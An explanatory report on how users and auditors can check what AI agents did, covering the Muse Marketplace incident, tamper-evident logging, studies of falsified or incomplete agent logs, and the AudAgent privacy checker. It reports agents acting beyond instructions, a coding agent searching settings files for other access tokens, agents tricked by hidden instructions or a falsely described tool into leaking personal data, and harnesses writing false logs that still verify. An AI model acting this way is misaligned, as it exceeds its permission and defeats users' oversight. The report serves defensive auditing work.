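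Only the file trace shows that the script opened her tax return. The gateway recorded the script as one call and couldn't record what the script did next. An innocent explanation is that the script searched every PDF in the folder for the invoice number.

She can then check the result the gateway logged for the script. If it contains only "£180", the script didn't return the text of the tax return to the model. The script could still have sent the file elsewhere, so she should also look for an unexpected network connection around 14:02:32. If she had relied on the agent's report and the payment record, she would have seen nothing wrong.

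### Who acted in an online account

Most online services were designed for people who act for themselves, so when an agent uses someone's account, the service may record the account holder as the one who acted. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders a shirt after the user asked it to find one for less than $30 but not to buy it.

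The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

This can happen partly because the user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, and the access token still permits purchases. The shop receives a valid token but not the restriction for this task, which stays with the agent provider, so it completes the order.

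Luitel proposes attaching a random task reference to every request, so that each company involved can record it. The reference alone would not prove that the user authorised a purchase, so the agent provider would also sign a record naming the account, the agent and the limits the user approved, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". If the agent placed an order anyway, the shop would check it against those limits and refuse it. The shop would then log the agent, the task reference, the rule, the time, the decision and the outcome.

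A reference shared between companies could also let them follow a person's activity across services. Luitel therefore wants it to be short-lived, contain no name or account number, and be visible only to the companies involved in the task.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already provides part of this by recording the limits the user approved and the information each participant saw. But it doesn't settle who pays for a mistake, how long companies must keep the records or how a user can retrieve them. The US standards agency NIST is also working on agent identity, but its proposed first effort covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

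Until services adopt something similar, users can make the agent's actions easier to tell from their own by giving it its own email address, a separate account where the service allows one, or a payment card that they never use themselves. A charge on that card then points to the agent. Muse's wallet, Link, generates a one-time card for a purchase, which may help in the same way. None of these measures shows whether the agent had permission for a given purchase.

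### Matt Robb and the Marketplace buyer

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He was selling a keyboard. According to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), Muse told Robb late that night that a buyer had come to his building at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 the buyer received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account.

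Robb said that Muse gave out his address, accepted a low price, and asked him about the sale only after the buyer had arrived. David Singleton of Meta's Muse team said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar cases Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission.

Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted at the time that Robb's screenshots and account were not enough to show that Muse had exceeded its permissions. The screenshots showed Muse's description of what had happened, but not what Robb had allowed beforehand.

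According to Grantham-Philips, it emerged in October that Robb had granted an "always allow" permission when he first let Muse use his Marketplace profile. He had also put his pickup address in a template for replies to prospective buyers. Meta told him this was why Muse could share the address, but he had still expected Muse to check with him before sharing it or accepting an offer.

Robb had therefore authorised more than he realised, but that doesn't explain a pricing error on another item. Muse seemingly suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the mistake. One permission can cover both a correct action and a mistaken one, so investigators need the instruction for each sale as well as the permission.

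The message history also had a weakness, because the messages came from Robb's account and the buyer had no obvious way to tell that software had written them. Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so the account's records were not independent of the agent's maker. If Robb had sold the keyboard on another company's site, he could have compared that company's records with Meta's.

### Agents that run in the company's cloud

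Meta calls each user's virtual machine Muse Secure VM. Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life* reports that a second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine. Meta designed Sentinel to check whatever Muse tries to do or send online, block anything that doesn't meet set privacy standards, and ask for the user's approval when needed. Meta also says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

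The user can see Muse's replies, its permission requests and the audit trail Meta displays. She can also check her other accounts for messages, orders, payments and sign-ins. These records are especially useful when Muse changes something, because an email it sent or an order it placed should also appear in those accounts.

She has to trust Meta about most of what happens inside the machine. She can't install a file trace there or put her own gateway in front of Muse's tools. She also can't confirm from outside that the audit trail lists every page the browser opened, that Sentinel checked every output, or that nobody at Meta looked at the data.

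A log of what Sentinel allowed and blocked would be valuable because Muse's model should not control it. But it would still be Meta's record, written on the same machine as Muse. If a fault or an attack affected the whole machine, this log and Muse's own record could be wrong in the same way.

Meta has planned an encrypted version to which only the user would hold the key. Even that version would not by itself prove that the audit trail is complete.

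Organisations can buy cloud agents with more extensive records. Microsoft's *Security overview* says that all actions on its cloud PCs for agents are "fully audited and attributed". Customers still rely on Microsoft for the auditing and attribution, but their administrators can manage the agent's identity and compare its activity with records from their other systems.

### What the law gives users

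In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who received it and, if possible, how long it will keep it. It normally has one month to reply, or up to three for complex requests, and usually can't charge.

This right can cover records of access. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S could learn when and why the bank had consulted his data, though not normally which employees had done it. Similar reasoning may apply to a log of an AI agent's accesses, though the case didn't involve an AI agent.

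A user should ask for specific items: all tool calls between two dates, the connected accounts the agent used, the approvals on record, any notes it saved in memory, and the recipients of her data. She can send a similar request to the mail provider or shop and compare the answers. She should act quickly because routine deletion may remove the log. The company can withhold parts whose disclosure would harm other people's rights. Her right to request data covers only what the company has, and data protection law has no general rule requiring the company to log every access.

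The United States has no general federal right of this kind, although California and some other states give residents similar rights. Grantham-Philips reports that users of OpenAI's dots can ask the company to let them access, delete or correct their personal information, but that their rights vary by location.

The EU AI Act requires providers and professional users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act's logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

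An agent that a company uses to screen job applicants could fall under these duties, unlike most household assistants. The logging rules don't give individuals a right to read the logs, so a user would still have to use data protection law.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. Luitel says the bill would generally require "custodial user agents", which act for a user under documented, limited and revocable authority, to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records.

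The bill would not expressly require records that can be traced from one company to another. So an agent provider could keep records of its agent's actions and still be unable to connect the shop's charge for the shirt to the instruction not to buy it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to introduce it again.

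## Making a log that reveals tampering

An action log can settle a dispute about what an agent did only if nobody has edited the log since. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, so that the user can check whether anyone has edited it.

How much protection a log needs depends on who might edit it and whether they hold the file, the keys that authenticate it, or both.

| Who might edit the log | Who holds the file | Who holds the keys |
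|---|---|---|
| An agent on the user's own computer | The user's account, which the agent often shares | Often the same account, so the agent may be able to use them |
| An intruder | The intruder, from the moment of the break-in | The intruder gets any keys that are on the machine at that moment |
| The company that runs a cloud agent | The company | The company, from the start |

The agent is the easiest of these to guard against, because the user can keep the log where the agent's tools can't reach it. The company is the hardest, because it can rewrite the whole log with genuine keys. A log kept by the user is also open to doubt, since the company could say she edited it before complaining. In a dispute, the most convincing log is one that neither side could have changed unnoticed.

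### Chaining the entries

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the woman's agent reads a file, takes a screenshot and sends an email. The hashes in the table are made up and much shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

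| Number | Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 Read invoice.pdf | H(0000 ‖ entry 1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03 Took a screenshot of Signal | H(7c1e ‖ entry 2) | a904 |
| 3 | 14:05 Sent an email to the plumber | H(a904 ‖ entry 3) | 52bd |

Suppose someone later changes "Signal" to "Calendar" in the second entry. Recalculating that entry's hash now gives e6f0 instead of a904, so the check fails there. That person can replace a904 with e6f0, but the third hash depends on the second. H(e6f0 ‖ entry 3) is 19d7, while the log still contains 52bd, so the check then fails at the third entry. Removing the screenshot entry or swapping it with the email entry also breaks the chain.

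The editor can get around this by recalculating every hash from the second entry onwards, which takes a laptop about a second even with a million entries. The resulting chain is valid. The only remaining sign of the edit is that the last hash has changed from 52bd to 19d7, which nobody will notice unless they have a copy of the original hash.

Cutting off the end of the log is easier still, because it requires no recalculation. If the editor deletes the email entry, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. A shortened log therefore looks the same as one that never had more entries. To detect the deletion, a verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log.

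### Signatures and erased keys

A digital signature can stop an intruder from passing off a recalculated chain as the original. The log's writer signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who has the file but not the private key can calculate 19d7 but can't sign it. Signatures on older hashes stay valid, though, so the intruder could still cut the log back to an earlier signed point. The owner of the private key could also rewrite the log and sign it again, as Meta could if it signed Muse's audit trail.

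An intruder who takes over the whole computer will usually find the key there as well. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed replacing the key after every entry. The computer shares a starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the entry, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old one. Leaving out a fixed label that they add to the calculation, the rule is:

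Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so the intruder can't use that key to forge the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can calculate every key and check every code. The computer also derives encryption keys from the same sequence, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

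The intruder can delete old entries but can't write valid replacements, so the trusted machine will notice the tampering when it next receives the log. To reveal a missing end too, the computer finishes each log with a closing entry and then erases the last key. A missing closing entry is suspicious, but a power cut can also cause it. Attackers can exploit this by making a deletion look like a crash, and *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) shows that a verifier who has only a secret key can't rule this out without further assumptions. Another defence combines the signatures on all entries into one, so nobody can cut off the end and keep a valid signature for the rest. *EmLog* (2017) reviews schemes of this kind.

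None of these methods protects what the computer writes after the break-in, because the intruder then decides what goes into the log. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge this limit and say their method is worthwhile only for machines without a constant, reliable connection, since other machines can send each entry to a trusted machine as they write it. Most computers that run agents today are online nearly all the time, so this simpler method is usually better for them.

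### Copies of the latest hash

When one party controls the machine and all the keys, the main protection is a copy of the latest hash held by someone else. Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, takes this approach. It runs inside an agent and writes each action as one line in a hash-chained file, which anyone can check without a key or an account. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an operator could still delete an embarrassing day's entries and recalculate the chain to make the file consistent again. To guard against this, an outside party called a witness regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash.

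A witness who had stored "3 entries, 52bd" would expose both the altered screenshot entry and the missing email. The witness would learn almost nothing about the woman, because the hash doesn't reveal the entries. Kuan plans to fund his work with a paid witness service. He says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

For an agent on her own computer, the woman could send the hash and the entry count to a friend once a day, or photograph them with a device the agent can't access, instead of paying for a service. The friend is the better witness, because her own photograph would satisfy her but might not satisfy a company she accuses of something. She shouldn't keep the only copy in a mailbox the agent can open.

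With a cloud agent, the user depends on the company to provide the hashes. A second server run by the same company wouldn't count as a witness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log under the operator's own control may be tamper-evident but still requires trust in the operator. A stored hash also protects only the entries that existed when the witness received it. If the company had already falsified an entry by then, the hash will match the false version.

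### Merkle trees

A chain is inefficient for checking a single entry, because the user needs everything between that entry and the latest hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that this could take 800 MB in a log of 80 million events. The paper's alternative, a version of the Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs and needs about 3 KB.

For a log with four entries, the software hashes each entry to get L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₄. It then calculates P = H(L₁ ‖ L₂) and Q = H(L₃ ‖ L₄), and hashes those together to get the root, R = H(P ‖ Q). If any entry is changed, the root changes too.

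An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For the third entry, the company sends the user the entry, L₄ and P. She hashes the entry to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the root she already has. She doesn't need to see the other three entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

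A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the user saved the root, P, when the log had only two entries. When the log has four entries, the company sends her Q, and she checks that H(P ‖ Q) equals the new root. If someone altered the second entry in the meantime, the company can't find a Q for which H(P ‖ Q) equals the new root.

A company could also keep two logs and show one to the user and the other to an auditor. Each log would pass every check on its own, so the user and the auditor have to compare the roots they received. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor. They also stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, which is a danger for a household assistant whose owner never reads its log.

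Web browsers already use this method to detect wrongly issued certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. Public logs record the certificates, and if a log's operator can't supply a promised inclusion proof, that failure is evidence against the operator, according to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). *Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of tree to AI agents' actions at the operating-system level.

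Crosby and Wallach describe an extension that would suit someone who wants to check only one kind of entry. The software labels certain entries, for example as "health", and carries the labels up the tree into the root. The company can then prove that it has handed over every entry with a given label, without revealing the others. The proof covers only entries that the software logged and labelled correctly.

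### Current designs for agent logs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes the most thoroughly measured design. It combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for each batch of actions, then stores a 32-byte hash for each batch on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party can rewrite. The main advantage of using the blockchain as the witness is that the two sides in a dispute need not have agreed on one beforehand.

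The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten positions. The table shows how often each design detected it.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

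The chain did not detect changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The results for changed and deleted entries seem to apply to an editor who leaves the other hashes alone. Someone who could recalculate the chain and the trees could alter the log without either detecting it, and only an outside copy would reveal the change.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an action, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. It used 512 bytes of storage per action, up from 272. The extra time is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model or a website. The workloads were mostly simulated, but a test on 38 recorded actions of a real coding agent showed a similar pattern.

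Blockchain fees depend on how often the system stores a hash. If it stores one for every 100 actions and the agent takes one action per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the log. Storing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates use processing measured on a test network and assumed prices. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that internal audits don't need a blockchain, and that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides accept it.

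The design also encrypts each entry with its own key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three entries and can't use them to read the rest.

Two other designs are internet drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards. The first is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026). The IETF lists the original version as an individual draft, so it isn't an adopted standard. Each record includes the hash of the complete previous record, and signatures are optional.

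The August revision adds two useful fields. One shows whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. A refusal logged beforehand is better evidence that a check actually blocked the agent. The other field identifies what wrote the record. Sharif recommends that a component independent of the agent write the records in more demanding uses, but lets agents write their own in the least demanding ones.

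Someone could use the draft's method of deleting personal data to hide an access. The software replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the old hash but not the content. The next record's link no longer matches what is there, but the checking software accepts the mismatch because the tombstone includes the old hash. The log would still show that a record had existed and when, but the chain couldn't prove that the stated reason for the deletion was genuine. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids the mismatch by erasing only the encrypted content. It leaves the entry and its hash in place and records the erasure as a new entry.

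The second draft is *AIVS* (Stone, 2026). In the March version, each row's hash covers its number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. It doesn't cover the inputs or outputs, which are the most important parts of the log for a user who wants to know what an agent read. In the earlier example, someone could change the screenshot's subject from Signal to Calendar, or replace the plumber's address with someone else's, and every hash and signature would still be valid.

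AIVS also packages the log with the public key and a program that checks the log. A forger could replace all three, so an auditor should get the key and the program from another source. Stone acknowledges that nothing outside the package confirms that the key is genuine, that the timestamps come from the agent's side, and that a malicious agent could record actions it never took and still produce a valid chain.

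### A valid log can be false or incomplete

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, as long as the user can compare it with an outside copy. It doesn't show that the entries were true or that the software recorded everything. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the harness of a coding agent called aider a hash chain over its own log and making it write false logs as it ran. The chain was valid in all 14 runs where the harness left out the model's reply and in all 14 where it added a sentence the model had never written.

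Logs can also have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model, and the logs looked complete.

Reading such logs carefully doesn't help much in spotting tampering. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each, and an AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Three people also read each log and decided by majority vote. They flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones.

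Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't close this gap. Two different histories can produce identical logs, including the signatures and any hashes that a witness has stored. In one, the agent sent emails A and B, both with permission. In the other, it also sent email C without permission and left it out of the log. Anyone who relies only on the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can't safely conclude that the agent always had permission.

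The proof assumes that no independent record would reveal email C. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a correctly signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The gateway's record proves that the fourth email exists, but not whether the agent sent it outside its logged route, the log lost the entry, or a person used the same account.

Zhao points out that proving an agent broke a rule can take much less evidence than clearing it. One email that the agent certainly sent, together with a complete list of permissions that doesn't cover sending it, proves a violation. Clearing the agent still requires a complete record.

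### Remedies and what each one trusts

One remedy is to have the component that grants access write the log. In *aiAuthZ*, this component is a gateway on a different machine from the agent. It adds each decision about a tool call to a numbered hash chain, and the agent holds none of the keys. Like any gateway, it can't record actions that bypass it, and the user has to trust whoever runs it.

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry, such as when the log jumps from 41 to 43. This works only if the agent can't assign the numbers itself, since an agent that hides an action can also leave it unnumbered. It is safer to compare the log with a second record written at the time by something other than the agent.

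Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison. Software outside the harness recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every program started and every file changed. A second program then compared this record with the harness's log. It treated items missing from the log as omissions and items found only in the log as inventions or alterations. Using rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

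The program did less well in a test on different logs. It detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs when using only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. After they added more exemptions, only one false alarm remained. A home user who compares two records can therefore expect some harmless mismatches at first.

This method assumes that the harness can't reach the model by another route and that the person running the second recorder is honest. In the test with fixed rules, the researchers blocked all other network connections. They also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched their own record exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, so users can't expect one to be built in.

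Hardware attestation lets a user's device check whether a company is running the software it claims to run. When the software starts in a protected area, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the chip protects. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of a published version. The device also includes a new random number in each request, so the company can't reuse an old answer.

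Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest protecting the gateway for an agent's tools in this way, but haven't built it. A user could then confirm that the gateway was running the published software, instead of trusting the company not to have switched off the logging. She would still have to trust the chip maker and whoever had reviewed the software, and to assume that the signing key was secret. The gateway also couldn't log actions outside the protected area.

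Meta's planned Confidential VM, the version of Muse's machine that only the user would have the key to, might allow this kind of check. Encryption alone would keep Meta from reading the log but wouldn't prove which software had written it. To prove that, Meta would also have to publish the software, let outsiders compare it with the chip's report, and include the logger and every route to the user's accounts in the protected part.

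| Remedy | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nobody without the private key can rewrite the log and sign it | The owner of the private key |
| Replaced and erased keys | An intruder can't forge entries from before the break-in | The machine that holds the first key, and that the computer really erased the old keys |
| Outside copy of the latest hash | It exposes rewriting and missing ends | The witness, and the accuracy of the entries at the time of the copy |
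| Logging by the component that grants access | Each call through the component leaves an entry | Whoever runs the component, and the absence of other routes |
| Comparison with a second record | It exposes omissions and inventions | The second writer, and that its record covers the same actions |
| Hardware attestation | It shows which software was running | The chip maker, the published software and the limits of the protected area |

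### Checking a log in order

The user or auditor should work on a copy of the log and check its integrity first, because she can learn little about the agent by comparing an edited log with other records. If no outside copy of the latest hash exists, she has to skip the third check and can't rule out that whoever controls the log and its keys has rewritten it.

| Check | What a failure can mean |
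|---|---|
| 1. Recalculate every hash from the first entry, and confirm that the hashes cover the inputs and results | Someone changed, added or removed an entry near the first mismatch; a software fault, a lawful deletion or a change of file format can have the same effect. If the hashes leave out the inputs and results, someone could have changed those unnoticed |
| 2. Check the signatures with a public key from outside the log | Someone without the private key changed the log, or the auditor has the wrong key |
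| 3. Compare the log with the witness's entry count and hash, or check a consistency proof | If the log is too short, someone cut off its end or restored an old backup. If the hash for the same number of entries differs, someone rewrote the log or kept two versions |
| 4. Look for gaps in the numbering, times that run backwards and missing closing entries | Entries are missing, the clock changed, or the software crashed |
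| 5. Compare the log with a second record in both directions | An action found only in the second record may be an omission, or another person's use of the account. One found only in the log may be an invention, or lie outside what the second record covers |
| 6. Confirm that the second record would have included every relevant action | The log may be accurate, but nobody can show that it is complete |

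## Judging whether each access served the task

Logs don't record why an agent opened a file, and the agent's own explanation may be false. A person or another program therefore has to infer the purpose from the request, the order of the steps and what the agent did with the data afterwards.

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples asks her agent to book a train. It reads her calendar, opens a newsletter and then opens her bank statements. The calendar is relevant to the booking, but the bank statements don't appear to be. Because the agent opened them right after the newsletter, she should check the newsletter for a hidden instruction. The order of the steps doesn't prove there was one, though, since the agent may have opened the statements to check whether she had already paid for a ticket.

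### Comparing accesses with the least the task needed

The most direct method is to list the minimum access the task needed and compare the log with that list. For the train, the list might include her calendar, her saved payment card and the railway's website. She should write it before opening the log, because an access can easily seem reasonable once she has seen it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent's work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

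This method flags some harmless reads. If the agent opens last year's ticket to find out whether she has a railcard, the read isn't strictly necessary, but it saves her money.

It also misses harmful reads that look necessary. An agent booking an international flight has a good reason to open a passport scan. If a hidden instruction on a travel page makes the agent send the passport number to a fake visa service, the log entry for the read looks the same as it would in a normal booking.

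The list also depends on how the user understands her own request, which can change while the agent works. Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed their goals after seeing partial results, for example by adding dishes to a food order once they saw the menu. The user should therefore compare the accesses with the whole conversation, including later requests.

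An access can serve the task and still go beyond what the user allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that hit a sign-in error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. A token would have helped it finish, but nobody had given it permission to use credentials that might belong to a different task.

### Following the data

A data-flow check looks for each sensitive item in everything the agent later sent or saved. In the flight example, it would show the passport number going to two recipients, the airline and the fake visa service. The transfer to the visa service reveals the theft, although the read itself looked normal.

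The simplest version searches for exact copies, so it fails when the agent rewords something. If the agent reads the clinic's bill and writes "she has regular medical appointments" in an email, the two texts may not share a phrase. An attacker could also tell the agent to encode the data first. Some uses leave no copy, such as when the agent reads her bank balance and picks a cheaper hotel.

A stricter version treats everything the model writes after reading a sensitive document as possibly derived from it. This catches reworded information, but reading one medical letter could put a warning on every message the agent sends for the rest of the session. Both versions also flag legitimate transfers, such as sending her address to a delivery company, and neither can track the data once the recipient has it.

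### Checking behaviour against a written policy with AudAgent

A written policy gives users a standard for judging accesses without guessing what a task needs. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) presents a tool that turns privacy policies into rules and checks an agent against them while it runs. Each rule covers a type of data, how the agent may collect it, for what purpose, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. One rule, based on the policy of the agent platform AutoGPT, lets an agent collect an email address from the user, use it for the task and send it to Google Workspace. As an illustration, the researchers added a 30-day limit on keeping the address.

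Four language models read each policy separately, and AudAgent keeps what at least three of them extract. Suppose each of M models judges a rule correctly with probability α, independently of the others, and m of them accept it. If right and wrong rules are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the rule is right is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, P is 0.94. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation, since the models may share training data. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the real figure is lower. They did differ in the test, where Claude found 12 categories of data in Anthropic's policy and Gemini found seven. Ten categories passed the vote.

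While the agent works, AudAgent captures the traffic between the agent's local software, the model and outside tools. Presidio, a Microsoft program that runs on the user's computer, picks out personal data such as names, email addresses and US Social Security numbers. AudAgent labels each item with its collection method, purpose, recipient and time. It uses a hierarchy of terms to recognise, for example, that an email address is contact information. It then follows each type of data through collection, use and disclosure, raises an alert if a rule forbids a step, and can block that step.

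In a demonstration of AudAgent, researchers asked a Claude-based agent to look up a friend called Bob and save a fuller contact profile. AudAgent flagged the agent's sending of Bob's email address to a web search tool. Anthropic's policy allowed this, but a rule the user had written prohibited it.

The researchers also tested how agents handled a Social Security number without AudAgent. The agents were based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all now more than a year old. All four refused to search the web for the number. The researchers then asked them to save it to the user's notes with a tool that was described as saving files but actually searched the web. GPT-4o refused, DeepSeek warned the user and asked for confirmation, and Claude and Gemini went ahead. It seems harsh to blame the last two, since the user had asked them to save the number and the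 tool's description was false. In a log, the harmful disclosure would have looked necessary. AudAgent's built-in rule blocks any collection or disclosure of these numbers, which would also block legitimate uses, such as on a tax form.

#### Accuracy, cost and blind spots

AudAgent adds little delay. Tasks took 0.12 to 0.51 seconds longer with it running, plus a one-time startup of 3.71 seconds. It performs much less well at detecting personal data.

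| Test set | Share of its detections that were correct | Share of the personal data it found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts from Promptfoo, a test suite for language models | 86% | 75% | 0.80 |
| 100 samples from Presidio's research data | 64% | 52% | 0.57 |

Zheng and colleagues prove that a clean result means the agent complied with the policy, but only if AudAgent detects all the sensitive data. In these tests AudAgent missed between a quarter and a half of that data, so an alert is more informative than the absence of one. The researchers also scored only how well AudAgent recognized data types and didn't measure how often it judged the purpose correctly.

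AudAgent uses a crude test of purpose: it labels an item relevant if it appears again later in the task, for example in a tool call, and irrelevant if it doesn't. It would label a phone number at the bottom of the plumber's email irrelevant, although reading it did no harm. The stolen passport number would count as relevant because it appeared again when the agent sent it to the thief. AudAgent could still catch the theft through its rule about recipients.

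The researchers chose this test partly because policies describe purposes in vague phrases, such as "to provide and improve our services". They counted six purposes in OpenAI's policy, which AudAgent reduces to two categories, relevant and irrelevant. Zheng says in RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* that policies are "often too high level" and that companies should describe their practices more specifically. Users can write stricter rules in ordinary language, as in the Bob example.

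AudAgent also works only if the software that controls the agent runs on the user's own device, so it can't check Muse. Even on a local agent, it checks mainly text, and it would probably miss a script that opens a tax return without passing its contents to the model or an outside service. It infers how long data is kept from when the data reappears in the agent's traffic, so it can't tell whether a company has deleted its copy.

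### Which uses of data people accept

Even a perfect account of what data a task needed wouldn't show whether the user minds the agent accessing it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a future assistant, and excluded two for invalid answers. Each participant decided on 20 requests in areas such as travel, health and finance. Five included data that the task didn't need. Participants chose whether to share each item always, just this once, not this time or never.

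Participants often shared more than necessary. They shared an item about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and 38% of the time even when they correctly recognised that it didn't. But they withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of the cases where the task did need them. So whether participants found a use acceptable depended only partly on whether it was necessary.

They also disagreed with one another, especially about sensitive data. They split almost evenly on sharing account credentials and employment details, but nearly all made the same choice about their music listening history. Wu and colleagues emphasise that preferences were fairly consistent, since 70% of pairs of participants had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. That level of agreement is easy to reach when most people accept most requests. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the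 data, emphasises the differences and notes that participants agreed unanimously on few items.

The researchers then built a model to predict each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model was limited to the roughly one quarter of cases where its confidence was highest. With no earlier decisions from the person, accuracy was 66.9%. Decisions on one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8 percentage points.

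A program that always predicted sharing would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were to share. The test also left out every answer that applied only once, which are probably the cases where people were least sure. Accuracy was 100% for fitness goals but 59% for payment details, where a mistake could cost the user money.

Automatically judging a user's log would have the same weakness. The model approved 15.2% of the items that people had refused. If a user would object to 20 accesses in a week, an audit with that error rate would approve about three of them. A better design would apply the user's own rules where she has written them, predict her judgement only in uncontroversial cases, and show her the rest. It should also report "not needed for the task" separately from "you would probably object", because judging what the task needed is different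 from guessing what she would object to.

Attackers might also try to influence such predictions. Brian Sathianathan of Iterate.ai warns in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* that instructions hidden in a PDF or a tool description could gradually change which data the system treats as necessary.

### The limits of human review

An agent that handles 20 small tasks a day, with 15 tool calls each, produces 300 log entries. Reading them at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, which is probably more than most people would spend every evening.

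People already skim much shorter lists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

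The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with people tiring or approving out of habit, and a person reading a long log could easily do the same.
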